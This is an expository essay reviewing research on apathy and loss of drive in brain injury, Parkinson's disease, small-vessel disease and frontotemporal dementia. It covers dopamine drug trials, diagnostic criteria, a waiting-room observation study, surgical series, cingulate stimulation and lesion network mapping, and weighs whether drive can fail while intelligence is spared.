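Drug responses in akinetic mutism have the same weakness. Arnts and colleagues trace the use of dopamine agonists back to Ross and Stewart, who in 1981 gave increasing doses of bromocriptine to a patient with a tumor near the third ventricle. The patient's movement and behavior improved dramatically. An agonist acts directly on the receiving cells, so it can bypass damaged dopamine fibers if those cells survive. Other reports describe improvement with L-DOPA, methylphenidate and atomoxetine. Methylphenidate raises both dopamine and noradrenaline, and atomoxetine does so mainly in the frontal cortex.

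Zolpidem is surprising among these drugs because it is a sleeping pill. A single dose restores speech and movement in some patients with akinetic mutism until it wears off. One theory is that it reduces overactivity in the pallidum, which is thought to sustain the condition. Whatever the mechanism, patients could not relearn a language within an hour, so the speed of the response shows that they had the ability all along.

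Doctors rarely publish cases in which a drug did nothing, and Arnts and colleagues warn that most studies of akinetic mutism lacked blinding, formal tests of behavior and periods without the drug. Palmisano and colleagues call for better trials of dopamine drugs after brain injury. Some patients improve a great deal, but without such trials we don't know what proportion do.

### Apathy after withdrawal

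The reverse experiment is to withdraw dopamine drugs. People with Parkinson's disease can often take less medication after surgeons implant an electrode that stimulates the subthalamic nucleus, because the stimulation improves their movement. In 2010 Stéphane Thobois and colleagues followed 63 patients who stopped dopamine agonists and greatly reduced L-DOPA after this operation. Thirty-four became apathetic, on average nearly five months later, and half of those had recovered by the end of a year. The researchers used brain scans to link the apathy to greater loss of dopamine fibers in the limbic and frontal parts of the system.

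The stimulation might have contributed to the apathy, since every patient received it. But Virginie Czernecki and colleagues had found in 2008 that ropinirole relieved such apathy in most of a small group of patients whose stimulation continued. This suggests that the lack of medication was a major cause.

In a randomized trial published in 2013, Thobois's group then gave 37 patients who had become apathetic after the operation either the agonist piribedil or a placebo for 12 weeks. Apathy scores fell by 35% with piribedil and by 3% with the placebo, a statistically significant difference. Piribedil, like ropinirole, acts on D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. According to *Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease*, D3 receptors are of special interest because they are found mainly in the limbic system and are less abundant in patients who have not yet taken any medication.

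The trial is good evidence for patients who have just lost most of their dopamine treatment, but it does not show what would help the many apathetic patients who are still taking theirs. Le Heron and colleagues cite a trial in which rotigotine, another agonist, did not significantly improve apathy in Parkinson's disease. In a small trial published in 2014, David Devos and colleagues chose patients who were apathetic despite the best available dopamine treatment, and found that rivastigmine, which raises acetylcholine, reduced their apathy more than a placebo did. Both results make sense if ordinary apathy involves more than a shortage of dopamine.

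### Too much pursuit

Dopamine agonists can also increase motivation too much. Some patients who take them develop *impulse-control disorders*, in which they gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively despite serious harm. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease and reported in 2010 that 13.6% had at least one such disorder. The figure was 17.1% among those taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the disorders often fade when a patient reduces or stops the agonist.

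If a retired teacher who never gambled starts emptying her savings at a casino, she may still get there on time, keep track of her accounts and skillfully hide the losses from her husband. Her reasoning serves the new goal as well as it served the old ones. If the tablets created the goal, they did so by changing what her brain treats as worth pursuing, and she didn't need to become more intelligent.

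In these patients, the extra motivation from an agonist tends to attach to a few powerful rewards rather than spread to activities such as gardening, reading and seeing friends. This also shows that drive is not a single quantity that a drug raises or lowers. KD may have shown the same pattern on a small scale. He earned more on ropinirole than on L-DOPA, but he also made more errors by looking before the light turned green.

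### Thinking in both states

To show that drive can change while intelligence stays the same, researchers should measure intelligence in both the high-drive and low-drive states. Few of these experiments did. Chong and colleagues used a short cognitive test only to exclude people with impairment. Le Heron and colleagues gave all their patients cognitive tests on medication, when they had more drive. The apathetic patients scored 89 out of 100 on a general cognitive screen and the others 94, a difference that could be due to chance. The apathetic patients were at least as good as the others at repeating strings of digits. The researchers did not give the patients these tests after the night without tablets, when they were least willing to work.

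The timing was better for KD, because Adam and colleagues measured his IQ before treatment, when he was severely apathetic, and found it normal. Even without a second test, it is therefore hard to argue that the drugs cured his apathy by repairing his intelligence. The report does not give his exact scores, and "normal" covers a wide range, so he could have lost some ability in the strokes and regained it on ropinirole, but he was not intellectually incapable before treatment.

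Dopamine drugs can affect thinking. In 2001 Roshan Cools and colleagues tested people with Parkinson's disease on and off medication and found that it helped them switch between tasks but made them worse at learning that a previously good choice had become a bad one. They suggested that a dose large enough for the most depleted parts of the striatum is too large for the parts that still have plenty of dopamine. Both abilities contribute to executive function, so a single summary score might stay the same while one improved and the other declined.

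Jane Powell and colleagues measured cognition repeatedly in a 1996 open trial of bromocriptine. Their 11 patients had lost motivation after a head injury or a hemorrhage around the brain. On the drug, the patients' motivation and cognitive test scores improved, but their mood did not. Eight kept their gains after stopping it. The researchers had deliberately chosen cognitive tests that depend on motivation or on the frontal lobes, so the scores may have risen because the patients tried harder. Like the mice in the maze, they may have had more ability than they showed when untreated. Practice or natural recovery could also explain the gains, since no one took a placebo.

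Placebo-controlled trials of methylphenidate in Alzheimer's disease have tested cognition before and after treatment. Prasad Padala and colleagues gave the drug or a placebo to 60 apathetic veterans for 12 weeks and reported in 2018 that both apathy and cognition improved more on the drug. Jacobo Mintzer and colleagues published a larger trial in 2021 that followed 200 patients for six months. On a 12-point scale, apathy fell by 4.5 points with methylphenidate and by 3.1 with the placebo. The clinicians' overall judgment also favored the drug, but the groups did not differ significantly on the cognitive tests.

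The second trial is more than three times as large, so its result deserves more weight. It suggests that a drug can raise drive slightly without measurably improving scores on mental tests, though a small accompanying change in thinking would be hard to detect. The patients also had dementia, so we cannot learn from them how much drive a person with intact intelligence can lose.

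## Apathy measured in patients with dementia, Parkinson's disease and small-vessel disease

Studies of many people with the same disease give a better idea of how often drive fails while reasoning survives, which case reports cannot show. Apathy is common in Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and *cerebral small-vessel disease*, in which damage to the brain's small arteries causes tiny strokes and harms the white matter. On average, apathetic patients do somewhat worse on mental tests than other patients with the same disease. This suggests that drive and intelligence are not entirely separate, but it is hard to work out why apathetic patients do worse.

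### How apathy became a diagnosis

In the early 1990s Robert Marin argued that apathy could be a syndrome of its own and not just a feature of depression or dementia. According to *An Update on Apathy in Alzheimer's Disease*, he looked for a loss of motivation in emotional responses, goal-directed thinking and purposeful behavior.

A European task force drew up formal criteria in 2008, and 23 experts revised them ten years later. Under the revised version, which Robert, Lanctôt and colleagues (2018) published in *Is it time to revise the diagnostic criteria for apathy*, a patient has apathy if all of these statements are true:

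1. The person does less goal-directed activity than before.
2. For at least four weeks, the change has affected at least two of three areas: behavior and thinking, emotion, and social interaction.
3. The change causes significant problems at home, at work or in another important part of life.
4. Physical disability, reduced consciousness, a drug or a major change in circumstances does not fully explain it.

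The criteria give five examples for each area. A patient might need prompting to do chores, take longer to choose from a menu, react less when someone needs help, or withdraw early from a conversation.

The experts replaced "motivation" with "goal-directed activity" because an observer can see what people do but has to infer their motivation. They also merged behavior and thinking into one area, since a problem with either makes a patient do less. Merging them is practical in a clinic, but it hides a difference that matters here, because a man who cannot plan a trip and a man who has a plan but never starts would meet the same criterion.

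In 2021 Miller, Robert and colleagues published *Diagnostic criteria for apathy in neurocognitive disorders*, a version of the apathy criteria for people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. Its three areas are initiative, interest and emotional responsiveness. NeurologyLive's *Neurocognitive Disorder Specific Apathy Criteria Developed* quotes Miller's complaint that researchers had commonly defined apathy by "arbitrary cut-offs" on rating scales. In 2024, his working group was still validating a checklist for the criteria, according to ISCTM's *BPSD Apathy Working Group Summary DC2024*.

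The choice of definition affects whether apathy appears to occur with intact intelligence. Marin's definition favors that finding because it excludes inactivity caused by cognitive impairment. The 2021 criteria require cognitive impairment, so nobody who meets them has a fully intact intellect. The 2018 criteria neither require nor exclude cognitive impairment, so they are the fairest of the three for testing whether apathy can occur without it.

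### Asking the patient or asking the family

Most studies measure apathy with a rating scale. These are among the most common:

| Scale | Who usually answers | Example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy Evaluation Scale | Patient, relative or clinician | Does someone have to tell the person what to do each day? |
| Starkstein Apathy Scale | Patient or caregiver | Is the person interested in learning new things? |
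| Lille Apathy Rating Scale | Patient, in an interview | How does the person spend an ordinary day? |
| Neuropsychiatric Inventory | Caregiver, in an interview | Has the patient lost interest in the world around them? |
| Dimensional Apathy Scale | Patient or caregiver | Does the person need encouragement to get started? |

Robert and colleagues advise caution with patients' own answers because some patients are unaware of how much they have changed. They recommend asking a caregiver who spends enough time with the patient, but caregivers have biases too.

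A woman who cares for her husband may rate him as more apathetic on a day when she is worn out. She may also lay out his clothes and start every meal because it is quicker, so she never finds out whether he would have done it himself. She can report that he did not phone his brother, but only he can say whether he thought of it. An informant's rating can therefore be accurate about how much a patient does without showing whether he no longer values things or no longer initiates them.

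One revision of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory is meant to limit these problems. According to *Measurement of Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinical Trials Targeting Alzheimer's Disease*, a clinician interviews both patient and caregiver, gathers any other information needed and then makes the final rating. In Parkinson's disease, the clinician also has to allow for a stiff face, a quiet voice and slow movement, which can all look like indifference.

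### Apathy without depression

Someone who has stopped seeing friends might be depressed, apathetic or both. In *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017) describe depression as weakening emotional responses to good things and strengthening those to bad things, and apathy as weakening both.

For their 1998 paper *Apathy Is Not Depression*, Levy, Cummings and colleagues rated apathy and depression in 154 people with one of five degenerative diseases. The two scores did not correlate across the whole sample. Apathy, but not depression, was associated with lower scores on a short cognitive test.

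Kirsch-Darrow and colleagues (2006) found apathy in 51% of 80 people with Parkinson's disease, and 29% of the 80 had apathy without depression. None of the 20 people they tested with dystonia, a different movement disorder, had apathy without depression. This makes it less likely that the apathy in Parkinson's disease was simply a reaction to having trouble moving.

Lohner and colleagues (2017) studied 196 people after a small deep stroke caused by small-vessel disease. Thirty-one had apathy only, 2 had depression only and 23 had both. More than half of the apathetic patients were therefore not depressed. Nearly all of the depressed patients were apathetic, which makes sense because loss of interest is a central symptom of depression. However, the researchers measured both conditions with the same depression questionnaire, and a separate apathy scale might have divided the patients differently.

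In a brain-scan study of 118 patients with small-vessel disease, Hollocks and colleagues (2015) linked apathy to damaged white matter, but found no such link for depression once they had accounted for apathy.

### How common is apathy?

In pooled estimates, apathy affects 49% of people with Alzheimer's disease (Zhao and colleagues, 2016) and about 40% of people with Parkinson's disease (den Brok and colleagues, 2015). Two meta-analyses from 2013 found apathy in roughly a third of people after a stroke. Among Lohner's patients with small-vessel disease, 28% had apathy.

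The rates behind these averages vary widely between studies. Del-Monte and colleagues give a range of 7% to 70% for Parkinson's disease alone. Apathy will be more common in a clinic for advanced cases than in a general practice, and a lower cut-off on the apathy scale will also raise the figure.

Apathy is nearly universal in behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia, the form that mainly changes behavior. Much of the best evidence on how apathy develops comes from families with inherited frontotemporal dementia, because researchers can study family members before they become ill.

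### Seven minutes in a waiting room

Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure apathy by watching what patients do. For *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, they furnished a room at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris as a staff lounge, with a sofa, games, magazines, food and drinks. Before the visit, participants or their caregivers listed the participants' favorite food, drinks, reading and music, and the researchers stocked the room to match. Six cameras covered the room, and each participant wore a motion sensor on the hip.

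The participants were 14 people with behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia, whose average age was 65, and 14 healthy people of similar age and education. All knew that the cameras were recording. The session lasted 45 minutes, but the analysis covers only the first seven, when the researchers encouraged people to explore the room and use whatever they liked.

The raters sorted what each person did into three categories. *Exploration* meant moving around, handling things or looking at something for up to 10 seconds. *Activity* meant doing something coherent for longer, such as reading a magazine. *Non-activity* meant staying in one place with no apparent occupation. The groups differed as follows:

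| Period | Patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| First 2 minutes | More non-activity and less exploration |
| Next 2 minutes | No significant difference |
| Last 3 minutes | Less sustained activity and *more* exploration |
| All 7 minutes | More non-activity (28% of the time compared with 4%); no significant difference in exploration, activity or acceleration |

Most of the patients went straight to a chair or the sofa and stayed still for more than a minute, which no healthy participant did. Healthy people typically looked around before settling into something, while the patients looked around only after sitting. The "exploration deficits" in the paper's title are therefore better described as a delay in exploring than as an overall loss of it.

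Patients were inactive for between 0% and 88% of the seven minutes. One healthy person was inactive for 58% of the time, which accounts for almost all of the healthy group's 4% average. With only 14 people in each group, a few unusual participants could change the results considerably. All but one of the raters knew who was ill, and that one rated only a subset of the videos. But the raters used precise definitions, and two raters disagreed by only about 6% on that subset.

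The patients' problem was obvious on video, but their questionnaire answers did not match their behavior very well. On the initiative part of the Dimensional Apathy Scale, they averaged 7.9 out of 24 and healthy people averaged 7.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why did they sit down?

Batrancourt and colleagues consider four explanations for the patients' inactivity:

1. **They did not value what was in the room.** Even their favorite things did not draw them in at first. This would also explain why the researchers saw none of the utilization behavior that they expected with so many objects in reach.
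2. **They valued the things but could not start.** This is the central problem in auto-activation deficit, and the disease damages some of the same areas, including the medial frontal cortex and often the caudate.
3. **They could not keep a goal in mind.** Reading or playing a game requires people to remember what they are doing. The researchers think this less likely, because healthy people began by exploring things in plain sight, which takes no long-term planning.
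4. **They misjudged the social situation.** People may feel that they should sit quietly in a waiting room, especially on camera. But the healthy participants explored anyway. Patients with poor social judgment might have ignored the convention or followed the invitation to the letter, and they did neither.

The researchers favor an explanation that combines low motivation and trouble starting, with disinhibition added later. Patients who explored more made more errors on the Hayling test, which requires people to suppress the obvious ending to a sentence. Their wandering at the end may have been aimless rather than a late return of drive.

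It seems unlikely that the patients were completely indifferent to the room. The raters recorded 10 instances of patients having a drink and 9 of patients using games, compared with 3 and 4 in the healthy group. Trouble starting fits the patients' behaviour in the early minutes better. However, prompting usually helps people with auto-activation deficit, and the researchers had told everyone to explore. That instruction may have been too vague to help, since the patients still had to decide what to do first. Asking them to do something more specific, such as choose a magazine, would help to test this.

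The study is less informative about intelligence. The patients averaged 22.9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and healthy people 29.6, so the patients had lost cognitive ability as well as drive. More inactive people scored lower on a short battery of frontal tests (FAB), but the researchers calculated this correlation across patients and healthy people combined. Because patients did worse on nearly everything, almost any two measures would correlate. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.58 between inactivity and the Starkstein apathy score. Researchers have to compare patients with other patients to find out whether apathy and poor thinking go together within a disease.

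### Apathy and thinking in Parkinson's disease

Del-Monte and colleagues describe a review by Alzahrani and Venneri in which 14 of 15 studies of Parkinson's disease found a link between apathy and cognitive performance. They conclude that the literature strongly demonstrates the link, but their table includes three studies, with 22, 45 and 55 patients, that found no link.

Those three studies are too small to be strong evidence against it. A correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant with 22 patients, and about 0.27 even with 55, so all three could easily have missed a modest relationship. However, the number of studies that found a link does not show how strong it is. Den Brok's meta-analysis suggests that the average difference is small, with apathetic patients scoring 1.4 points lower than others on the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination. In the apple-tree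 experiment by Le Heron and colleagues, the gap on a longer screening test was small enough to be due to chance.

The kind of test also matters. Varanese and colleagues compared 23 apathetic patients with 25 others on memory, attention and executive function. The groups differed in recall and on executive tasks, but Del-Monte and colleagues report no difference in recognition. Recall tests require people to search their memory without help, whereas recognition tests show them the answer among other items. LD, the kitchen aide who recovered much of his drive, similarly remembered far more words when he had cues. Some of the apathetic patients' apparent cognitive deficit may therefore be the same lack of self-started effort that keeps them inactive at home.

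Del-Monte and colleagues' text presents this result as apathy predicting cognitive decline, but their table presents memory and executive scores as predictors of apathy. A difference between two groups doesn't show which problem came first. Dujardin and colleagues (2009) followed patients over time, starting with 40 people with Parkinson's disease who had neither dementia nor depression. After 18 months, more of the apathetic patients than of the others had developed dementia.

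None of the studies in Del-Monte's table lists fluid intelligence among the abilities it measured. Duncan's group showed that people with lower fluid intelligence also tend to do worse on executive tests. A link between apathy and an executive score could therefore reflect weaker general reasoning, a specific problem with planning, or less effort during the test. A matrix test such as Raven's would help separate the first two.

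### Small-vessel disease

Small-vessel disease damages the white matter that connects the frontal lobes with the basal ganglia and thalamus. In Lohner's study, patients with apathy did worse on tests of executive function and processing speed, but not on tests of memory and orientation. Depression was not related to performance on either group of tests.

The selective result counts against the idea that apathetic patients do badly on all tests because they do not care about being tested. But the executive score included speed, so it does not measure reasoning alone.

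Tay and colleagues (2020) tested whether apathy predicts later dementia in two groups of patients with small-vessel disease, a British group of 121 and a Dutch group of 352. In both, patients with more apathy at the outset were more likely to develop dementia, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and initial cognitive scores. Depression did not predict dementia in either group.

### Before the disease begins

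Faults in three genes, *MAPT*, *GRN* and *C9orf72*, cause many cases of inherited frontotemporal dementia. A blood test can identify carriers long before any symptoms, so researchers can look for apathy earlier. Malpetti, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Apathy in presymptomatic genetic frontotemporal dementia predicts cognitive decline*, followed 304 carriers without dementia and 296 relatives who had not inherited the fault. The carriers were 44 on average, about 14 years younger than their affected relatives had been when they became ill.

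For each participant, someone who knew them well answered questions about the participant's enthusiasm, interest in new things and concern for family and friends. Participants also took the Digit Symbol test, in which they used a key pairing digits with symbols to fill in as many matching symbols as possible in a fixed time. The test requires attention, working memory, speed and the ability to apply rules. The researchers repeated the assessments each year for two years.

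The carriers' apathy increased and their Digit Symbol scores fell slightly. Neither changed significantly in the relatives. Carriers who were more apathetic at the start declined faster on the test. In standard deviations per year, and leaving aside how close a person was to the expected age of onset, the estimate was roughly

change in test score = −0.064 − 0.038 × initial apathy

where zero means the average apathy of relatives without the gene. A carrier at that level would lose 0.064 standard deviations a year. Someone two standard deviations more apathetic would lose 0.14. On a scale like that of IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, this is a difference between losing about one point a year and about two. It would be too small for a family to notice, but a person could lose a lot over a decade if it continued.

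Low test scores at the start did not predict a faster increase in apathy. But the researchers did not test whether apathy predicted a decline in scores significantly better than low scores predicted an increase in apathy, so the results do not establish that drive fails before thinking. The researchers also measured apathy with a questionnaire and thinking with a single timed test, and one of these might detect early disease better.

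The rise in apathy ratings is unlikely to be due to relatives being quick to see signs of a dementia they know runs in the family. People without the gene fault came from the same families, and their ratings did not rise significantly. Depression is also an unlikely explanation. Among the 81 participants with any sign of it, those with worse depression were not significantly more apathetic.

Evidence from people who are already ill is similar but less precise. *Elucidating the Neurobiological Underpinnings of Mild Behavioral Impairment in Tauopathies*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Tavares and colleagues in which apathy and disinhibition were the most common first symptoms of inherited frontotemporal dementia, followed by cognitive problems. The first symptom reported may not be the first change, though, because a family may notice that someone has stopped calling long before anyone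 notices a slightly lower test score.

The order may also depend on the gene. *Longitudinal Cognitive Changes in Genetic Frontotemporal Dementia Within the GENFI Cohort* reports that carriers of the *C9orf72* mutation did worse on attention, executive function and verbal fluency before they had symptoms, and declined relatively little after that. Malpetti and colleagues had too few carriers of each mutation to analyze them separately.

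### Damage that spreads

These correlations make it harder to argue that drive and intelligence are cleanly separate, since apathy helps predict who will develop dementia. But one disease could damage both systems without either depending on the other.

Spearman's model of *g* shows how, if the common factor is now the total amount of damage. If damage correlates at 0.5 with apathy and at −0.6 with reasoning, and nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be the product:

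0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30

This would happen even if the brain used completely different tissue for drive and for reasoning.

Spreading damage could also explain why apathy appears before cognitive decline. If a disease started in the anterior cingulate and reached the lateral frontal cortex five years later, the patient would first lose initiative and later begin to reason poorly. Apathy would then predict cognitive decline, but treating the apathy would not protect the patient's reasoning.

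Malpetti and colleagues found some support for this account. Carriers with less gray matter in the frontal lobes and cingulate cortex at the start became apathetic faster, and across all participants, those with smaller frontal lobes tended to have lower Digit Symbol scores. But the links with later apathy were only just significant in two of the five regions tested, and the carriers whose brains shrank fastest were not the ones whose apathy increased fastest.

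Apathy could also contribute to the decline. A woman who stops reading, working and meeting friends gets less mental exercise, and she may skip the walks and medication that protect her arteries. Or her scores may fall because she tries less hard on the tests each year. Malpetti and colleagues suggest that treating apathy might slow decline, which could work if inactivity is part of the cause but not if both problems come only from spreading damage. In the larger methylphenidate trial in Alzheimer's disease, apathy improved without a measurable benefit on cognitive tests. This result fits slightly better with the same damage causing both problems separately, but a six-month trial in people who already have dementia is weak evidence about prevention.

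### Impaired but not apathetic

Even if apathy and reasoning really are correlated, many patients can be exceptions. If the correlation is −0.30 and both follow a normal distribution, about 40% of the more apathetic half of patients will still reason better than the median patient.

Many patients have impaired thinking but remain active. About half of the people with Alzheimer's disease in Zhao's meta-analysis did not have apathy, although Alzheimer's dementia by definition impairs cognition enough to interfere with daily life. A man may forget his daughter's visit within an hour and still get up early, insist on gardening and repeatedly try to leave the house for a job he retired from years ago.

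*Diagnostic accuracy of research criteria for prodromal frontotemporal dementia* reports on an earlier stage of disease. Of 117 gene carriers with mild symptoms, 85 had an impaired score on at least one cognitive test and 25 had apathy, so at least 60 had a cognitive impairment without apathy.

Most of those impairments were not losses of reasoning. Two-thirds of the carriers did badly at naming pictures and 45% did badly on a simple test of speed and attention, but only about 16% did badly on a harder version that requires switching between numbers and letters. Among 281 healthy relatives, 17% also had at least one low score, which is to be expected when people take seven tests. The figures show that someone can struggle for words or work slowly without becoming apathetic, but they provide little evidence about how often drive survives a severe loss of fluid intelligence.

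People with the opposite pattern are harder to count, because most studies compare average scores and do not report how many apathetic patients scored normally. Den Brok and colleagues still found apathy in people with Parkinson's disease after excluding those with cognitive impairment. But a normal result on a short screening test is much weaker evidence of intact reasoning than LD's average score on Raven's Matrices, because a bright person can lose much of their reasoning ability and still know the date, copy a drawing and count backward by sevens.

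## Surgery, brain stimulation and maps of the damage

Degenerative diseases spread too widely to show clearly which circuits a person's drive depends on. A surgeon knows much more precisely which tissue is gone, and a researcher who stimulates the brain can choose the place and the moment. *Causal mapping of human brain function* (Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these methods with brain scans of people without damage, which reveal only correlations. For example, a region might become active whenever people try hard, even if they can try just as hard without it.

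### Sparing the cingulum

A *butterfly glioma* is a brain tumor that spreads into both hemispheres through the corpus callosum, the band of fibers that joins them. Surgeons often consider these tumors inoperable, partly because removing one from the frontal lobes can cause abulia. Burks, Bonney and colleagues (2016), in *A method for safely resecting anterior butterfly gliomas*, reviewed 40 patients of one surgeon. He used standard methods on 25 of them. He kept the other 15 awake for part of the operation, gave them attention tasks, and tried to preserve the *cingulum*, a bundle of fibers that runs along the cingulate gyrus and connects it with other regions.

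The same surgeon, Michael Sughrue, later changed how he removed tumors from the upper medial frontal lobe. These operations can cause *supplementary motor area syndrome*, which leaves patients mute and weak on one side of the body even though the main pathway for movement is intact. From 2015 he mapped and tried to spare the *frontal aslant tract*, which connects the supplementary motor area with speech areas on the outer side of the frontal lobe. *The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* (Briggs, Allan and colleagues, 2021) compared patients from before and after this change. The table gives the results of both studies, using the abulia rates reported in *Surgery vs. Biopsy in the Treatment of Butterfly Glioblastoma*.

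| Problem after surgery | Older technique | Tract-sparing technique |
|---|---|---|
| Abulia immediately afterward | 11 of 25 (44%) | 1 of 15 (7%), temporary |
| Abulia at six weeks | 7 of 25 (28%) | Not reported separately |
| Temporary supplementary motor area syndrome | 11 of 23 | 2 of 22 |
| Permanent supplementary motor area syndrome | 3 of 23 | 0 of 22 |

If the technique made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. Greater caution does not seem to explain the gap, since the surgeon still removed more than 90% of the tumor in 13 of the 15 patients whose cingulum he tried to spare. But the patients were not randomly assigned, and the new method changed two things at once. A surgeon whose patient is awake can stop when the patient's attention falters, which might prevent abulia regardless of which fibers are nearby.

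The second comparison avoids this problem because patients in both groups were awake, but the surgeon had more experience by the time he operated on the later group. Briggs and colleagues also admit that swelling after surgery makes it almost impossible to check whether the tract survived, and that avoiding the tract also tends to protect the supplementary motor area. The difference in permanent cases could easily be due to chance.

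Surgeons can also remove parts of the cingulate gyrus without obvious harm. *Microsurgical resection of gliomas of the cingulate gyrus* pooled five series with 295 patients and estimated that about half had no new deficit after the operation. The tumors were in different parts of this long gyrus, so the outcome may depend more on the exact site and the connections the surgeon cuts than on whether the operation involves the cingulate.

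### A man who sorted cards but did not speak

*Postoperative Abulia Following Resection of Bilateral Anterior Cingulate Gyrus Glioblastoma* (Sugii, Tamura and Ishikawa, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with a large malignant tumor in both anterior cingulate gyri and the upper part of the left frontal lobe. Surgeons first removed the left frontal part, and afterward he could still hold simple conversations and look after himself under supervision on the ward. In a second operation, they removed the tumor from both anterior cingulate gyri, taking only tissue that contrast dye made bright on the scan. Surgeons generally assume that such tissue no longer does anything useful.

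Afterward he stopped speaking and hardly moved on his own. He nodded in response to commands, and with persistent prompting he could get out of bed, walk with a frame and brush his teeth. He also followed objects with his eyes, grabbed them and held on to them. He never improved, and he moved to a long-term care facility.

He was too impaired for standard tests, but when a therapist told him to, he could sort playing cards by color and stack those with the same number, so he still understood instructions and could apply a simple rule. Habib's professor failed a much harder card test, in which he had to discover the rule. Sorting by color is too easy to show whether the surgical patient's reasoning was intact, and he had no intelligence score from before surgery for comparison.

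The case also involved more than the removal of both anterior cingulates. The man already spoke less and showed less initiative before the first operation. The tumor extended into the medial frontal cortex and corpus callosum, and a scan after the second operation showed a new stroke in the corpus callosum. In another surgical series, *Tumor resection in paramedian structures of the frontal lobe*, all three patients whose consciousness was disturbed for more than three days also had strokes in the corpus callosum. They mostly regained their everyday functioning by three months, so a callosal stroke alone may not explain a permanent loss of initiative, but it could have contributed.

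Surgeons sometimes destroy small parts of both anterior cingulates to treat chronic pain or severe psychiatric illness. These patients usually have only mild problems with attention and initiative. Sugii and colleagues suggest that enough tissue survives to keep the region working. If so, a patient might lose drive permanently only when very little of the region is left on either side.

### Stimulating the will to persevere

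Unlike surgery, electrical stimulation removes no tissue and changes brain activity for only a few seconds. Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, doctors often implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and they stimulate one small area at a time while the patient is awake. In *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) report what two such patients felt when the current reached the *anterior midcingulate cortex*, the rear part of what many researchers call the anterior cingulate.

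*Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect* (Yong, 2013) quotes the first man as saying that his chest tightened, his heart beat faster, and he felt as if he were driving toward a storm on the far side of a hill and had to get through it. When his surgeon asked whether the feeling was negative or positive, he called it "more of a positive thing like: push harder." The second man had a shaky feeling in his neck, worried that something bad was about to happen, and felt he would have to fight through it.

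On *sham* trials, the doctors went through the same steps without delivering any current, and neither man reported the feeling. It also disappeared when the doctors stimulated a place 5 millimeters away. Expectation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole feeling.

However, sham trials do not show what the feeling was. People also feel a pounding heart and a tight chest before a frightening challenge, so the current may have produced only these bodily changes, and the men may have added the storm and the determination to explain them. The surgeon's question also offered only two answers. And although the men described wanting to push on, they had no task to work on, so we do not know whether they would have worked longer at a puzzle or squeezed a grip harder for money. Their accounts are strikingly similar, but two people are too few to show how often stimulation has this effect.

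Parvizi's group has since collected many more cases. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, a 2026 preprint by Lyu, Allen and colleagues, describes 660 stimulation sites in the cingulate and the neighboring precuneus in 63 people, including some from earlier studies. Patients reported a feeling in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. Stimulation produced feelings most often around the midcingulate, at 71% of sites on the left and 58% on the right.

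But people mostly felt simple sensations or movements in the body there. Across all 660 sites, 13% produced more complex experiences, including the will to persevere and a sense of floating in space. Lyu and colleagues do not say how many patients felt the will to persevere. Another stimulation study, *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, also found that bodily sensations such as numbness and tingling shocks were the most common response.

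Lyu and colleagues also found that responsive and silent sites often lay within 5 millimeters of each other. The responsive sites had stronger connections with the posterior *insula*, a region deep in the side of the brain that processes signals from the body. This makes it more plausible that the two men's feelings originated in the body. The feelings could still be relevant to drive, since the body's preparation for effort may help make someone exert it.

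### How lesion network mapping works

The anterior cingulate cannot be the whole story, because many patients lose initiative after damage somewhere else. *Lesion network mapping* is an attempt to find what such scattered injuries have in common ("lesion" means an area of damage). In 2018 Darby, Joutsa and colleagues, in *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, applied it to 28 published cases of akinetic mutism or abulia. The damage was in the globus pallidus in 29% of cases, the thalamus in 25%, the anterior cingulate in 21%, the caudate in 18% and the brainstem in 11%. The method has five steps:

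1. Trace each patient's damage from the published scan onto a standard map of the brain.
2. Take scans of 1,000 healthy people lying at rest, and measure how closely activity at the damaged location rises and falls with activity at every other point. This correlation is called *functional connectivity*.
3. Keep the points where the correlation is statistically reliable across the 1,000 people. They form that patient's network map.
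4. Lay the patients' maps on top of one another and find the points that appear in most of them.
5. Repeat the process with damage that causes a different symptom, and look for connections that are stronger in the first group.

All 28 injuries were in places connected to the same part of the anterior cingulate. Darby and colleagues also studied 50 patients with *alien limb*, who do not feel responsible for the movements of an arm or leg. In 45 of them, the damaged location was connected to a point in the precuneus, toward the back of the inner wall of the brain.

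A perfect score of 28 out of 28 sounds more impressive than it is, because the test in step 3 is easy to pass. Darby and colleagues kept points with a *t* value of at least 5, where

t = average correlation / (spread / √number of people)

If the correlation varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.03 would be enough to pass the threshold with 1,000 people, but with 100 people it would have to be 0.10. Sperber and Dadashi objected to the arbitrary threshold and number of scans. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, acknowledged that researchers currently have some freedom to choose both.

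The comparison in step 5 is therefore better evidence. Darby and colleagues compared the injuries that caused akinetic mutism or abulia with 25 injuries that had paralyzed one side of the body, since patients with that paralysis cannot move but still want to. The injuries that caused akinetic mutism or abulia had significantly stronger connections to the anterior cingulate. But damage that causes paralysis usually lies along the pathways for movement, so the two groups may differ only because different structures were injured. A stricter comparison would use people who had damage to the same structures but stayed active. Such people are common, since most of the patients in Bhatia and Marsden's review did not have abulia.

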